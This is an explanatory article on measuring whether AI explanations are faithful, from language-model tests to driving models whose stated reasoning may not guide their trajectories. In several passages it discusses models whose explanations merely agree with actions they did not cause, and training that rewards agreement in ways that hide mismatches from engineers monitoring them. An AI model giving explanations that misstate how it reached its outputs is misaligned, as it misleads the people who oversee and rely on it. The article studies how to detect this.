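The collection with false copies had the highest similarity and the lowest consistency. A passage with the wrong speed of light is as similar to a question about the speed of light as a passage with the right one, so similarity doesn't distinguish them for the retriever. The study is small, with one run per question, and the same model wrote and rated the answers.

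In four cases from the collection with false copies, the answer was right but its consistency score was only 0.41. In one of them, the system correctly gave the speed of light as 299,792,458 metres per second, although another retrieved passage put it at about 250,000 kilometres per second. If the generator took the value from the correct passage and cited that passage, the citation was faithful, and the low score came entirely from the incorrect passage, which there was good reason to ignore.

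## Does agreement between stated reasons and actions show that the reasons are real?

Many systems give their reasons in words. A language model may answer a question and add a sentence saying why, or a driving model may write "slow down for the red light" and then plan the car's trajectory. People tend to believe the reason when it fits the answer or the action.

How much a match between a stated reason and an action can show depends on what produced them. The match is self-consistency if one language model writes both the reason and the answer, but agreement between modules if one module writes the reason and another produces the action. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compares four driving models that work with images, language and actions, and shows that such models come in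 both forms.

| Driving model | What writes the reasoning | What plans the trajectory | What the planner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | A language model | The same model | Everything the model has read and written |
| Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 | A language model | A separate module | The language model's internal state, which covers the images and the reasoning |
| ORION | A language model | A separate module | A vector from the language model, not the text |

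In all four models, the camera images can influence the trajectory without going through the stated reasoning. Manalu and colleagues left out a fifth model, OmniDrive, because its planner doesn't use the reasoning at all. Its reasoning could match its trajectory only because both start from the same scene.

### Keeping the story straight

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that the usual tests of written explanations measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. These tests make a change and check how the model's outputs differ. One inserts a word into the question and counts the explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the new word. Another adds a hint about which answer the user expects, and several others alter the chain of thought.

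None of these tests examines how the model computed its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model may use different internal processes for the answer and the explanation. These processes may not even share parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A model that has learned to imitate people's answers and explanations could produce an answer and an explanation that agree without using either to produce the other. In a system with separate modules, the answer and the explanation come from different processes by design.

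Parcalabescu and Frank compare tests of this agreement to a police interrogation, in which a suspect may take hours to give an inconsistent answer. Passing such a test is therefore only provisional evidence that the stated reasons are real.

### How CC-SHAP works

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. It does not require changing the question's wording.

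Suppose a model labels the review "Dull, beautiful film" as negative and gives the explanation "It's dull". CC-SHAP first estimates each word's Shapley value, its contribution to the probability of "negative". If the values are 0.4 for "dull", −0.1 for "beautiful" and 0 for "film", dividing each by the sum of their absolute values, 0.5, gives ratios of 0.8, −0.2 and 0. Raw Shapley values depend on how probable the output was, so without this division the values for an answer and an explanation would be hard to compare.

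The same calculation then gives a set of ratios for each word of the explanation. If the ratios are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for "It's", and 0.8, 0 and 0.2 for "dull", their averages are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The last step compares the answer's list with the explanation's list, using a standard measure called cosine similarity:

CC-SHAP = sum of the products of matching ratios ÷ (length of the answer's list × length of the explanation's list)

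The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared ratios. Here the score is 0.44 ÷ (0.825 × 0.663), or 0.80. A score of 1 means the answer and the explanation drew on the input words in the same proportions, and −1 means the proportions were exactly opposite.

Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP gets closer to a model's inner workings than the other tests do, but they still class it as a measure of self-consistency. One reason is that if the model in the example had written "It isn't dull", the explanation might have drawn on the same words in the same proportions, and its score could have been just as high.

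### Eleven models, five tasks

Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and seven existing tests on 11 open language models, with 100 examples from each of five tasks. Nobody knew which explanations were faithful, so the researchers could only compare the tests with one another, and the tests disagreed. The table shows the results for chains of thought on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each percentage is the share of examples that the test counted as faithful.

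| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest an answer in the question | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Cut the chain of thought short | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Replace it with dots | 57% | 27% | 0% |
| Add a mistake to it | 58% | 18% | 0% |
| Reword it | 47% | 71% | 100% |
| CC-SHAP (from −1 to 1) | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

GPT-2, a small model from 2019, is the clearest example of the problem. Its accuracy was 37 per cent on a task where guessing gives 33, and it almost never changed its answer, whatever the researchers did to the input. It passed the first test because it ignored the suggestions. It also passed the rewording test every time, because rewording a chain of thought should not change the answer. It always failed the other three tests, in which the answer should change. These test scores reflect GPT-2's insensitivity to its input and give almost no information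 about its explanations.

Average CC-SHAP scores ranged from −0.37 to 0.35 across all models and tasks, so even the highest was far from 1. That score came from GPT-2, on a common-sense task where it did no better than guessing. CC-SHAP was more stable from run to run than the other tests, and it correlated most often with the one that inserts a word into the question. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than the versions without chat training. Model size made no clear difference.

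To choose between faithfulness tests that disagree, researchers need cases where the correct answer is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) creates such cases by editing models, then scores each test by how often it ranks a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one.

### Must the answer and the explanation use the same inputs?

Parcalabescu and Frank justify CC-SHAP by claiming that an explanation can be faithful only if the input words contribute to it in much the same way as they contribute to the answer. This requirement is stronger than self-consistency, and it is doubtful.

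Their later work found that models that take pictures as well as text were less self-consistent than text-only ones, because the picture mattered more for the explanations than for the answers. Perhaps the models barely used the picture to answer and then described it to make the answer seem justified. But a faithful explanation could produce the same difference. If the question is "Is there an animal in the picture, yes or no?", the answer is a single word, and the phrase "yes or no" may do a lot to determine it. The explanation "there is a brown dog on the left" has to get the dog, its colour and its position from the picture. A low CC-SHAP score therefore can't distinguish a faithful explanation from one made up to justify the answer.

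The requirement is mistaken because whether an explanation is true doesn't depend on how it was produced. Suppose a program rejects a loan application because the income is too low, and a clerk reads the program's log and writes "rejected because of low income". The explanation is faithful even though the program and the clerk worked from different inputs, the application and the log. A module that writes explanations from another module's records could be faithful in the same way.

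A sounder requirement is that the inputs an explanation cites as important are the ones that mattered for the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank mention a study by Matton and others that makes this kind of comparison. This requirement rules out both "it isn't dull" and a reason that cites the wrong word, but it doesn't rule out the clerk's case.

### Reasons and trajectories in a driving model

Driving is a good place to study mismatches between stated reasoning and action, because a car can visibly fail to do what its reasoning calls for. *Drive the Thoughts* examines 150 pairs of reasoning and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's open driving model. The researchers ran the model in a simulator built from recordings of real drives.

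They first judged the reasoning without looking at the trajectory. They called it reliable if it described the scene accurately, proposed a safe manoeuvre and gave a reason that supported the manoeuvre. Of the 150 cases, 50 failed, 43 of them because the camera images did not support what the model had written. For example, the model wrote that the car should keep its distance from the vehicle ahead in its lane, but that vehicle was in the next lane. The reasoning was reliable in 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes.

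The researchers left the 50 unreliable cases out of the comparison with trajectories because a match with a false reason is uninformative. If the car keeps its distance from the vehicle in the next lane, the trajectory matches the reasoning, but the reasoning gave no good grounds for driving that way. If it doesn't, it may be driving well despite the false statement. A match also doesn't show whether the reason is faithful, because the reader would see the same match either way. The model may have misjudged which lane the vehicle was in, in which case the reason is false but faithful. Or the car may have been going to hold that speed anyway, and the model wrote a sentence that often accompanies steady driving.

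That left 100 pairs with reliable reasoning. In 26 of them, the trajectory did not match the reasoning. The researchers also judged whether each trajectory would create a hazard.

| Trajectory | Unsafe | Safe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the reasoning | 2 | 72 | 3% |
| Did not match | 7 | 19 | 27% |

A mismatch was therefore a useful warning, although most of the mismatched trajectories were safe. A match did not guarantee safety, since 2 of the 9 unsafe trajectories did what the reasoning called for, as did 5 of the 15 in a second set of unsafe trajectories that the researchers picked from hazardous scenes. These numbers are small, and one person labelled most of the pairs. The researchers also chose the scenes for variety, so the rates may differ in ordinary driving.

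The figures measure safety, and an unsafe trajectory can have a faithful explanation. If the model writes "change lane to the left" and the trajectory stays in the lane, the sentence misdescribes the trajectory. It may still accurately describe what the language model planned, because in Alpamayo 1.5 a separate module produces the trajectory and may not have carried out the plan. An engineer who knows the design would look for the fault between the two modules.

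A match is harder to interpret. Both modules have access to the camera images, so if each responds sensibly to a red light, the explanation and the trajectory will match even if neither influenced the other.

Manalu and colleagues found that AutoVLA's reasoning and actions usually agree, even though what the reasoning says seems to have a limited effect on the actions. When the reasoning called for a move to the left or right, the trajectory ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from another. Yet rewriting the reasoning to call for something different changed the trajectory much less than deleting the reasoning did. The reasoning and the trajectory may agree so often because both can follow the driving instruction that the model also receives. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory responded more consistently to changes in the meaning of its reasoning, but it ended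 on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would give.

The figure for Alpamayo 1.5 is probably too low, because a bend in the road can hide a small move. In one case from *Drive the Thoughts*, the model's stated plan was to nudge left around a rubbish bin, and the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. But the lane curved to the right. Measured from the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left, as stated. Alpamayo 1.5's explanations often describe small nudges like this one. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" trajectories typically ended about 7 metres apart, so the side they ended on is a better guide for that model.

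### Rewarding the match

Several developers now train driving models to make the reasoning and the trajectory agree. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) does this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A program translates the trajectory into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behaviour from the reasoning. The output gets a reward of 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't work out what the reasoning calls for.

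*Commit2Drive* (2026) lists related methods, including DriveMA and SimLingo. DriveMA names a manoeuvre before it plans the trajectory, and its training rewards agreement between the two. SimLingo's planner is trained to follow language instructions in simulated alternative futures.

NVIDIA tested its rewards one at a time on a small version of Alpamayo-R1. Another model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference text for the same scene.

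| Training | Reasoning grade | Agreement | Trajectory error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Rewards for reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When the developers rewarded only the reasoning, it improved greatly but agreement fell, so the model could learn to write better reasons without driving accordingly. Adding the agreement reward raised agreement to 0.85 and made the trajectories more accurate.

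This rise is weak evidence that the reasons became more faithful. The trajectory may have come to follow the reasoning, which is what NVIDIA wanted. But the language model sees the same images when it writes its reasoning, so it may instead have learned to predict the trajectory. The program also checks only the manoeuvre, so the stated reason never affects this reward. If the model writes "slow down because the light is red" and the car slows down, the reward is 1 even if the car slowed for a pedestrian.

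The rule may not be good at judging manoeuvres either. *Drive the Thoughts* rebuilt it from NVIDIA's description and tested it on the paper's 100 reliable pairs. It caught 9 of the 26 mismatches that people had found and wrongly flagged 13 matching pairs. The paper's best monitor, a large language model that also received the car's position relative to its lane, caught 21 with 4 false alarms. The rebuilt rule may differ from NVIDIA's, but if the two are similar, a model can earn the reward for pairs that people would say don't match.

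Rewarding agreement can also make mismatches less useful as a warning. In *Drive the Thoughts*, mismatched trajectories were unsafe much more often than matching ones. In NVIDIA's experiment, adding the agreement reward removed most of the mismatches that the rule could detect, but close encounters rose slightly, from 5.8 to 6.2 per cent. An engineer watching for mismatches would have seen far fewer, though the car was no safer. Close encounters fell the most, to 3.7 per cent, when the developers also rewarded safety directly.

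### Better driving with the same reasons

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the model's driving. Training that rewards good driving could make the reasoning more functional without making it more faithful.

To see what such training does, they used 200 driving scenes to compare the Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator read both versions' reasoning for each scene and judged whether the two differed in substance and whether each matched the picture. The researchers then checked which version's trajectory was closer to a human driver's.

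The steering improved most reliably in scenes where the later version's reasoning was also better. But it often improved where the reasoning had stayed the same, including scenes where neither version's reasoning matched the picture, and it improved in some scenes where the earlier version had the better reasoning. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and steering inconclusive.

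This result doesn't show that the reasons were unfaithful. "Slow down for the car ahead" fits both clumsy and smooth braking, so a model can get better at carrying out a plan without describing it differently. The cases where the reasoning got worse and the driving got better are stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, because the improvement must have come from something missing from the stated reasoning.

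Foutter and colleagues then checked agreement at more points than NVIDIA's reward. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and the name of a manoeuvre, and then produces a trajectory. They trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to judge whether each of five pairs of these steps fitted together, and used its judgements as rewards. The table shows how often each pair fitted in about 20,000 German driving scenes, as judged by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

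| Pair | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for trajectory only | Rewards for trajectory and all five pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Description and justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre and trajectory | 60.1% | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Justification and trajectory | 43.2% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
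| Overall | 27.7% | 43.4% | 61.4% |

Before the extra training, the justification matched the named manoeuvre 95 per cent of the time but the trajectory only 43 per cent. One model can easily keep the text of a single passage consistent. Someone who read only the text would have found it coherent and had no sign that the car was often about to do something else.

The middle column matters most for faithfulness. Rewarding only trajectory accuracy raised overall agreement from 27.7 to 43.4 per cent, although the reward did not depend on the words. Better driving alone can raise agreement. If a model writes sentences that describe sensible driving and separately learns to drive more sensibly, its sentences and trajectories will match more often even if neither affects the other.

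The highest scores also call for caution because Pinocchio learned from Gemini's verdicts, and Gemini then graded the model that Pinocchio had trained. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. But if it has a bias that people don't share, the training would have rewarded that too. Training on all five pairs also made the trajectories about 4 per cent less accurate than training on trajectories alone.

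Foutter and colleagues prove that strict faithfulness, in which each step depends only on the one before it and the trajectory depends only on the named manoeuvre, requires agreement on every pair. Hardly any real driving models work this way. In Alpamayo-R1, the module that produces the trajectory also has access to the camera images, which it needs because "turn left" doesn't specify how sharply to turn. The proof doesn't apply to such models, and a reason can be a faithful but partial account of the trajectory.

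They also point out that agreement doesn't prove the stated reasons are real. A model can write a description, a justification and a manoeuvre that all fit its trajectory, yet compute the trajectory directly from the images. Its agreement score would be perfect, even though deleting or rewriting the text would not change where the car went.

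## Which tests can establish faithfulness in a modular system?

An agreement score compares outputs that a system has already produced, so it can't distinguish a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one that fits the same outputs. Researchers can often distinguish them with an intervention, because the two explanations predict different results once something is changed.

In the picture of three red cars and two blue ones, a find module that has taken over filter's job marks three cars when the question is about red cars and two when the question is "How many cars are blue?" A find module that does its own job marks all five both times, because both programs start by finding the cars. The networks containing these modules answer both questions correctly, so their answers don't reveal the difference. The test needs no human markings, since it compares the module's outputs for the two questions.

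Other interventions expose the other faults from the same example.

| Fault | Intervention | Module that does its own job | Module with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find also does filter's job | Ask for blue cars instead of red | Find still marks 5 cars | Find switches from 3 cars to 2 |
| Count also does filter's job | Give count marks on all 5 cars | Count returns 5 | Count returns 3 |
| Filter also does find's job | Give filter the 5 cars and a red postbox | Filter keeps 4 regions | Filter keeps 3 regions |

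Each test checks only one property. For example, a find module that marked everything on the road would pass the blue-car test, because its output would not depend on the colour in the question.

### Changing what one module passes to the next

The tests in the last two rows of the table change an intermediate output and check whether the next module responds as the program predicts. Researchers have done the same with driving models, where the intermediate output is the written reasoning.

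*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in a driving simulator. The study first measured agreement by labelling both the reasoning and the action as accelerating, holding speed or slowing down, with more than one label allowed in ambiguous cases. ORION's actions matched its reasoning 74 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell as low as 13 per cent on the approach to a stopped car. Such drops occurred partly because the Alpamayo models slowed down early, and their reasoning still called for braking when the car had almost stopped.

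The researchers then replaced each model's reasoning with their own text and kept everything else the same. As a control, they also reinserted the model's original reasoning, which moved the trajectory by at most 2 millimetres.

On an empty road, giving Alpamayo 1.5 the sentence "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane" reduced the distance it planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.35 metres on average. A sentence about a stationary car reduced it by 0.39 metres, and one calling for acceleration increased it by 0.08 metres. When the model drove with the stationary-car sentence inserted at every step, it covered 20 metres less in the first six seconds than it did with its own reasoning.

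ORION also responded to the inserted text, but not to its meaning. Texts that called for a stop because of a pedestrian, an animal or a red light made it plan to go slightly further. Its average speed was 8.2 metres per second with the pedestrian text, compared with 6.5 normally. One of its own texts, which called for steady speed, made it slow down, and the same words in random order slowed it just as much. The word "depicts", repeated to the same length, slowed it about twice as much.

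Ranking the models by agreement therefore put them in the wrong order. ORION's reasoning and trajectory matched because both responded to the same scene, whereas Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning influenced where the car went. That influence can be dangerous. When the researchers put a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text saying that the road was clear, Alpamayo's car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. When a stopped car filled the lane instead, the text had no effect and Alpamayo's car always stopped.

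The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The Alpamayo models learned from real roads, and unfamiliar simulated images may have made them rely more on the text. ORION's training data came from the same simulator, so this concern doesn't apply to its results.

Manalu and colleagues ran a similar test with recordings of real drives. They edited each model's reasoning in several ways and measured how far the trajectory moved on average. They then subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase, since a model may react to any change of wording. They also blanked the camera input to see how far the trajectory could move. The table gives the results in metres. ORION was tested on scenes from a different dataset than the other models.

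| Model | Delete the reasoning | Replace it with full stops | Rewrite the decision | Blank the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Deleting a model's reasoning tests whether the model needs some text in that position, whereas rewriting it tests whether the meaning matters. Deletion alone would suggest that AutoVLA uses its reasoning and Alpamayo 1.5 doesn't. But Alpamayo 1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three kinds of edit that changed the meaning, with effects 14 to 19 per cent as large as that of blanking the cameras. Alpamayo-R1 responded to the rewritten decision but hardly at all to the other two edits.

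An explanation can be faithful even if its effect on the trajectory is small. Blanking the cameras removes the lane, the other cars and everything else the model uses to steer, so a sentence about one decision should change the trajectory less.

Editing the text also can't show whether the stated reason is true. Suppose ORION writes "slow down because the light is red", and its planner slows the car because of the red light in the image, without using the sentence. The sentence still correctly explains why the car slowed, but editing it would not change what the car does. To test whether the red light made the car slow down, a researcher has to change the light in the image.

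Manalu and colleagues took the object that a model had named as its reason, erased it from the camera images, and ran the model again. The new reasoning never mentioned the erased object as if it were still there, but the trajectory did not always change with the reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to "nudge right" around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote "nudge left", but its trajectory stayed about the same.

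This kind of test takes a lot of work. The edited images required 3,246 object outlines, which people reviewed by hand. Tests that edit the text take less work but need a suitable output to edit. Manalu and colleagues had to leave out one model because it always writes its plan in a fixed template, and another because they could not change its decision without disturbing the coordinates it also writes as text.

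### When the reasoning and the trajectory change together

What a test can show depends on where the researcher intervenes. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) changed the camera images without editing the reasoning. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 driving scenes, first with clean images and then with eight kinds of degradation: four levels of noise, darkness, glare, and light and heavy fog. They used the same random seed each time, so any difference came from the images.

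That gave 15,968 comparisons. In the 5,443 where the reasoning changed by at least one word, the trajectory deviated from the clean one by 21.8 metres on average, 5.3 times the 4.1 metres when the reasoning stayed the same. These figures combine the gaps at all 64 points of a trajectory. If they are the square root of the summed squares, as the formula implies, the typical gap at a single point was about 2.7 metres when the reasoning changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't.

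The result does not establish that the reasoning steers the car, because fog can change the reasoning and the trajectory separately. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link correlational. The text edits suggest that a common cause explains much of the link, since Alpamayo-R1 responded only weakly to most changes in the meaning of its reasoning.

A change in the reasoning still predicted large deviations fairly well. When the reasoning changed, the deviation exceeded 5 metres 83 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent of all deviations that large came with a change in the reasoning. The test also takes little computation, about 40 hours on one graphics processor for the main experiment. But it compares each degraded image with a clean copy, which a car in real fog doesn't have.

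### Removing or replacing a module

Removing a module shows whether the system needs it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj did this by limiting Alpamayo-R1 to one word-piece of reasoning, and its average error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. The reasoning therefore seems to help the model drive, though the researchers note that they changed the length of the text as well as its content.

Removing an input is particularly useful when two explanations each look right on their own. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. One explanation highlights the lungs in the X-ray, and another highlights the word "cough" in the notes. These explanations agree with each other and with medical knowledge, but the model may not have used the X-ray. Agarwal proposes removing one input and measuring how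 the explanation for the other changes. A simpler test is to remove the X-ray and see whether the diagnosis changes.

A system may have used a part even if removing that part doesn't change the output. When two retrieved passages both name Berlin, for example, a researcher has to remove both at once to see that the generator relied on them. The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of parts.

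Replacing a module with a better one can reveal more than removing it. Suppose a researcher replaces the find module, which marks only red cars, with a detector that correctly marks all five cars. If the filter module never learned to remove anything, it passes on all five, and the answer changes from 3 to 5. Improving one module has made the system worse, which would be very unlikely if each module did its own job. The test needs a replacement whose output has the same form as the original's, and one may not exist when modules exchange embeddings.

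### Comparing with known answers

Another approach is to compare explanations with an answer the researchers already know. Subramanian and colleagues did this by having experts mark the regions that each module should output. The markings take experts time to make, and they show what a module should have done, which may differ from what it did.

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* tested models on 55 driving questions for which people had identified the camera that showed the evidence. The researchers split the six cameras into two groups of three, so that only one group contained that camera, and gave each model one group at a time. In 59 per cent of cases, a model gave the same answer with either group alone as with all six. In these cases the model could reach its answer without the identified camera, even though people had correctly identified where the evidence was.

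Researchers can avoid this problem by making changes to the data themselves. Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages, and Gilpin added errors to object labels, so both knew what they had changed. These cases are artificial, though, and a method that handles them well may do worse on the reasons a system learns in training.

### Predicting behaviour

If an explanation is faithful, it should help someone predict what the system will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a second patient, whose profile came from the same dataset and differed in one or two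 features. They predicted once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the benefit as:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the accuracy of the predictions from 0.80 to 0.86, they reduce the number of errors by 30 per cent (0.06 ÷ 0.20).

Across 7,000 pairs of questions on seven subjects, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent among the models tested. It averaged 43 per cent on questions about diabetes and 6 per cent on moral dilemmas. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. It chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

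Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the replacement explanations still provided about nine tenths of the gain, so most of it doesn't depend on the explanation coming from the process that produced the answer. This may be because the models weigh the same features in similar ways.

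This test needs no access to the inside of a system, so an engineer could apply it to a bought-in module or to the whole system. If a retriever's explanation attributes its ranking to the word "today", the explanation should help predict which passage comes first when "today" is missing. The test doesn't show what produced the predicted behaviour. "I slow down for red lights" predicts ORION's behaviour well if ORION slows down for red lights, whatever role the sentence played. Mayne and colleagues also warn that the result is an average and depends on which similar cases the researchers choose, so it offers little assurance about rare and dangerous cases.

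Another test, used in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, is whether a model can predict its own behaviour. Ten models guessed a film's genres from its plot summary or its poster, and predicted what they would answer given both. When the researchers supplied the missing input, the answer typically changed for 70 per cent of films, but the models had predicted a change for less than 10 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the prompt, which described repeating the current answer as normal. When the researchers removed that hint for two models, the typical share of films for which they predicted a change rose from 10 to 32 per cent.

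### Testing the tests

A faithfulness measure can be wrong, and researchers can check it only with cases where they know which explanation is faithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* creates such cases in pairs. The researchers edit one copy of a model to treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second. A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score, and choosing at random would do so half the time.

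The evaluation covered seven measures on four tasks with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table shows the range of results for the measures that apply to chains of thought, including CC-SHAP, which compares how the input words contribute to the answer and to the explanation.

| Measure | Lowest of eight results | Highest of eight results |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain of thought short | 0.29 | 0.75 |
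| Replace it with dots | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Add a mistake to it | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Reword it | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.32 | 0.94 |

No measure reliably did better than chance. Rewording came closest, but only five of its eight results were statistically significant. On the fact-checking task, replacing the text with dots picked the faithful explanation 82 per cent of the time with Qwen but only 28 per cent with Gemma. An engineer who validated this measure on one model and used it on another could be badly misled.

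The two remaining measures, which apply to explanations written after the answer, scored close to zero. One of them is a version of the prediction test. Both return only a few values, so they often give the two explanations the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. When the researchers scored the chain-of-thought measures on a graded scale instead of pass or fail, the results improved greatly, rising from 0.01 to 0.82 for dots on the fact-checking task with Qwen. Mayne and colleagues average over thousands of cases, so ties matter less to their results.

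The edits are also a weak point, because the main experiments made them by stating the new fact in the prompt, and a model might not rely on it. To check, the researchers measured how predictable each explanation was to the model, assuming that the faithful one should be more predictable. The explanation labelled faithful was more predictable in nearly all the fact-checking cases but in fewer than half of the analogies. CC-SHAP's best and worst results, 0.94 and 0.32, both came from the analogies, where it is least certain that the explanations labelled faithful were faithful.

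### Why good tests can rank explanations differently

Even tests that work as intended can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues compare eight criteria for judging attributions and selections of important inputs. They find that the criteria differ in how they interpret an explanation, which input changes they use to test it, and how they combine the results.

Two of these criteria are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency measures how much the probability of the answer falls when the model receives only the selected inputs, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when the model receives everything except those inputs, so a large fall is good. In an invented example, passages A and B both name Berlin as the capital, and passage C makes clear that the question is about Germany today. When the model receives all three, it gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.9.

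| Explanation | Probability with only this passage | Fall | Probability without this passage | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Passage C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The explanation that names A scores higher on sufficiency, because A nearly produces the answer alone. The one that names C scores higher on comprehensiveness, because B can replace A but nothing can replace C. Both results are correct. A third criterion, infidelity, measures how well the numbers in an attribution predict how much the output changes, and it could give another ranking.

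Shanklin and colleagues consider whether such disagreement arises because people disagree about what faithfulness is, complete the same general requirement in different ways, or measure the same thing with different errors. They argue that the second explanation fits best, since all eight criteria check a claim against the model's behaviour and differ in the content or scope of that claim. More accurate measurement would therefore not make the rankings agree.

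The purpose of the explanation can settle some of these choices. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The official guidance gives two example methods, which compare the applicant either with people who scored at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants. Someone with a modest income and a short credit history could get a different main reason from each. An engineer who needs to know which passage to correct has a reason to use comprehensiveness, while sufficiency better suits a reader who wants to check an answer against one source. In a modular system, the engineer would also have to choose whether to let the retriever replace a removed passage.

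Their analysis covers tests that change a model's inputs and leave the model itself fixed. It does not cover tests that replace a module or retrain a model without some of its inputs.

### Unnatural states

A common objection to interventions is that they can put a system into a state it never meets in normal use. A model that has never seen half a sentence or a row of full stops may behave oddly when given one, and that behaviour is weak evidence of how it uses complete reasoning. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* suggests this may be why cutting a chain of thought short gave such different results for its two models. The same objection applies to ORION's response to 150 repetitions of "depicts".

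Researchers can reduce the problem by making realistic changes. Manalu and colleagues took some replacement sentences from the same model's reasoning about other scenes, and chose their object-erasing tool after five people had rated the realism of its pictures. Mayne and colleagues used real records as similar cases because random edits can produce medically impossible patients. Controls also help. In VLADriveBench, reinserting the reasoning showed that insertion alone had no effect. Subtracting the effect of a paraphrase corrects for sensitivity to wording, but not to strange text.

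The objection is weaker when the explanation covers the new state. Suppose a filter module has only received red cars, because the find module removed the others, and a researcher gives it a blue one. The program describes filter as the step that removes cars that aren't red, so if it keeps the blue car, the description is wrong, even though the input was unfamiliar.

### Using agreement to choose cases

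Interventions require running a system many times and often require editing images or text, so engineers can't apply them to every output. Comparing the explanations a system already produces takes much less work and can help engineers decide what to investigate.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, investigating only the mismatched pairs would have found 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories with about a quarter of the work. Automatic monitors can do part of the sorting if they have the right information. *Drive the Thoughts* tested four language models as judges and scored them with F1, which combines the share of real mismatches found with the share of alarms that were right. The models scored 0.56 to 0.62 when they received only the trajectory's coordinates, and 0.65 to 0.82 when they also received the car's position relative to its lane.

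Testing only mismatches would have missed ORION, whose reasoning matched its actions but did not guide them. Engineers therefore also need to intervene on some cases where the explanations agree, and on modules that agree more than faithful modules should.

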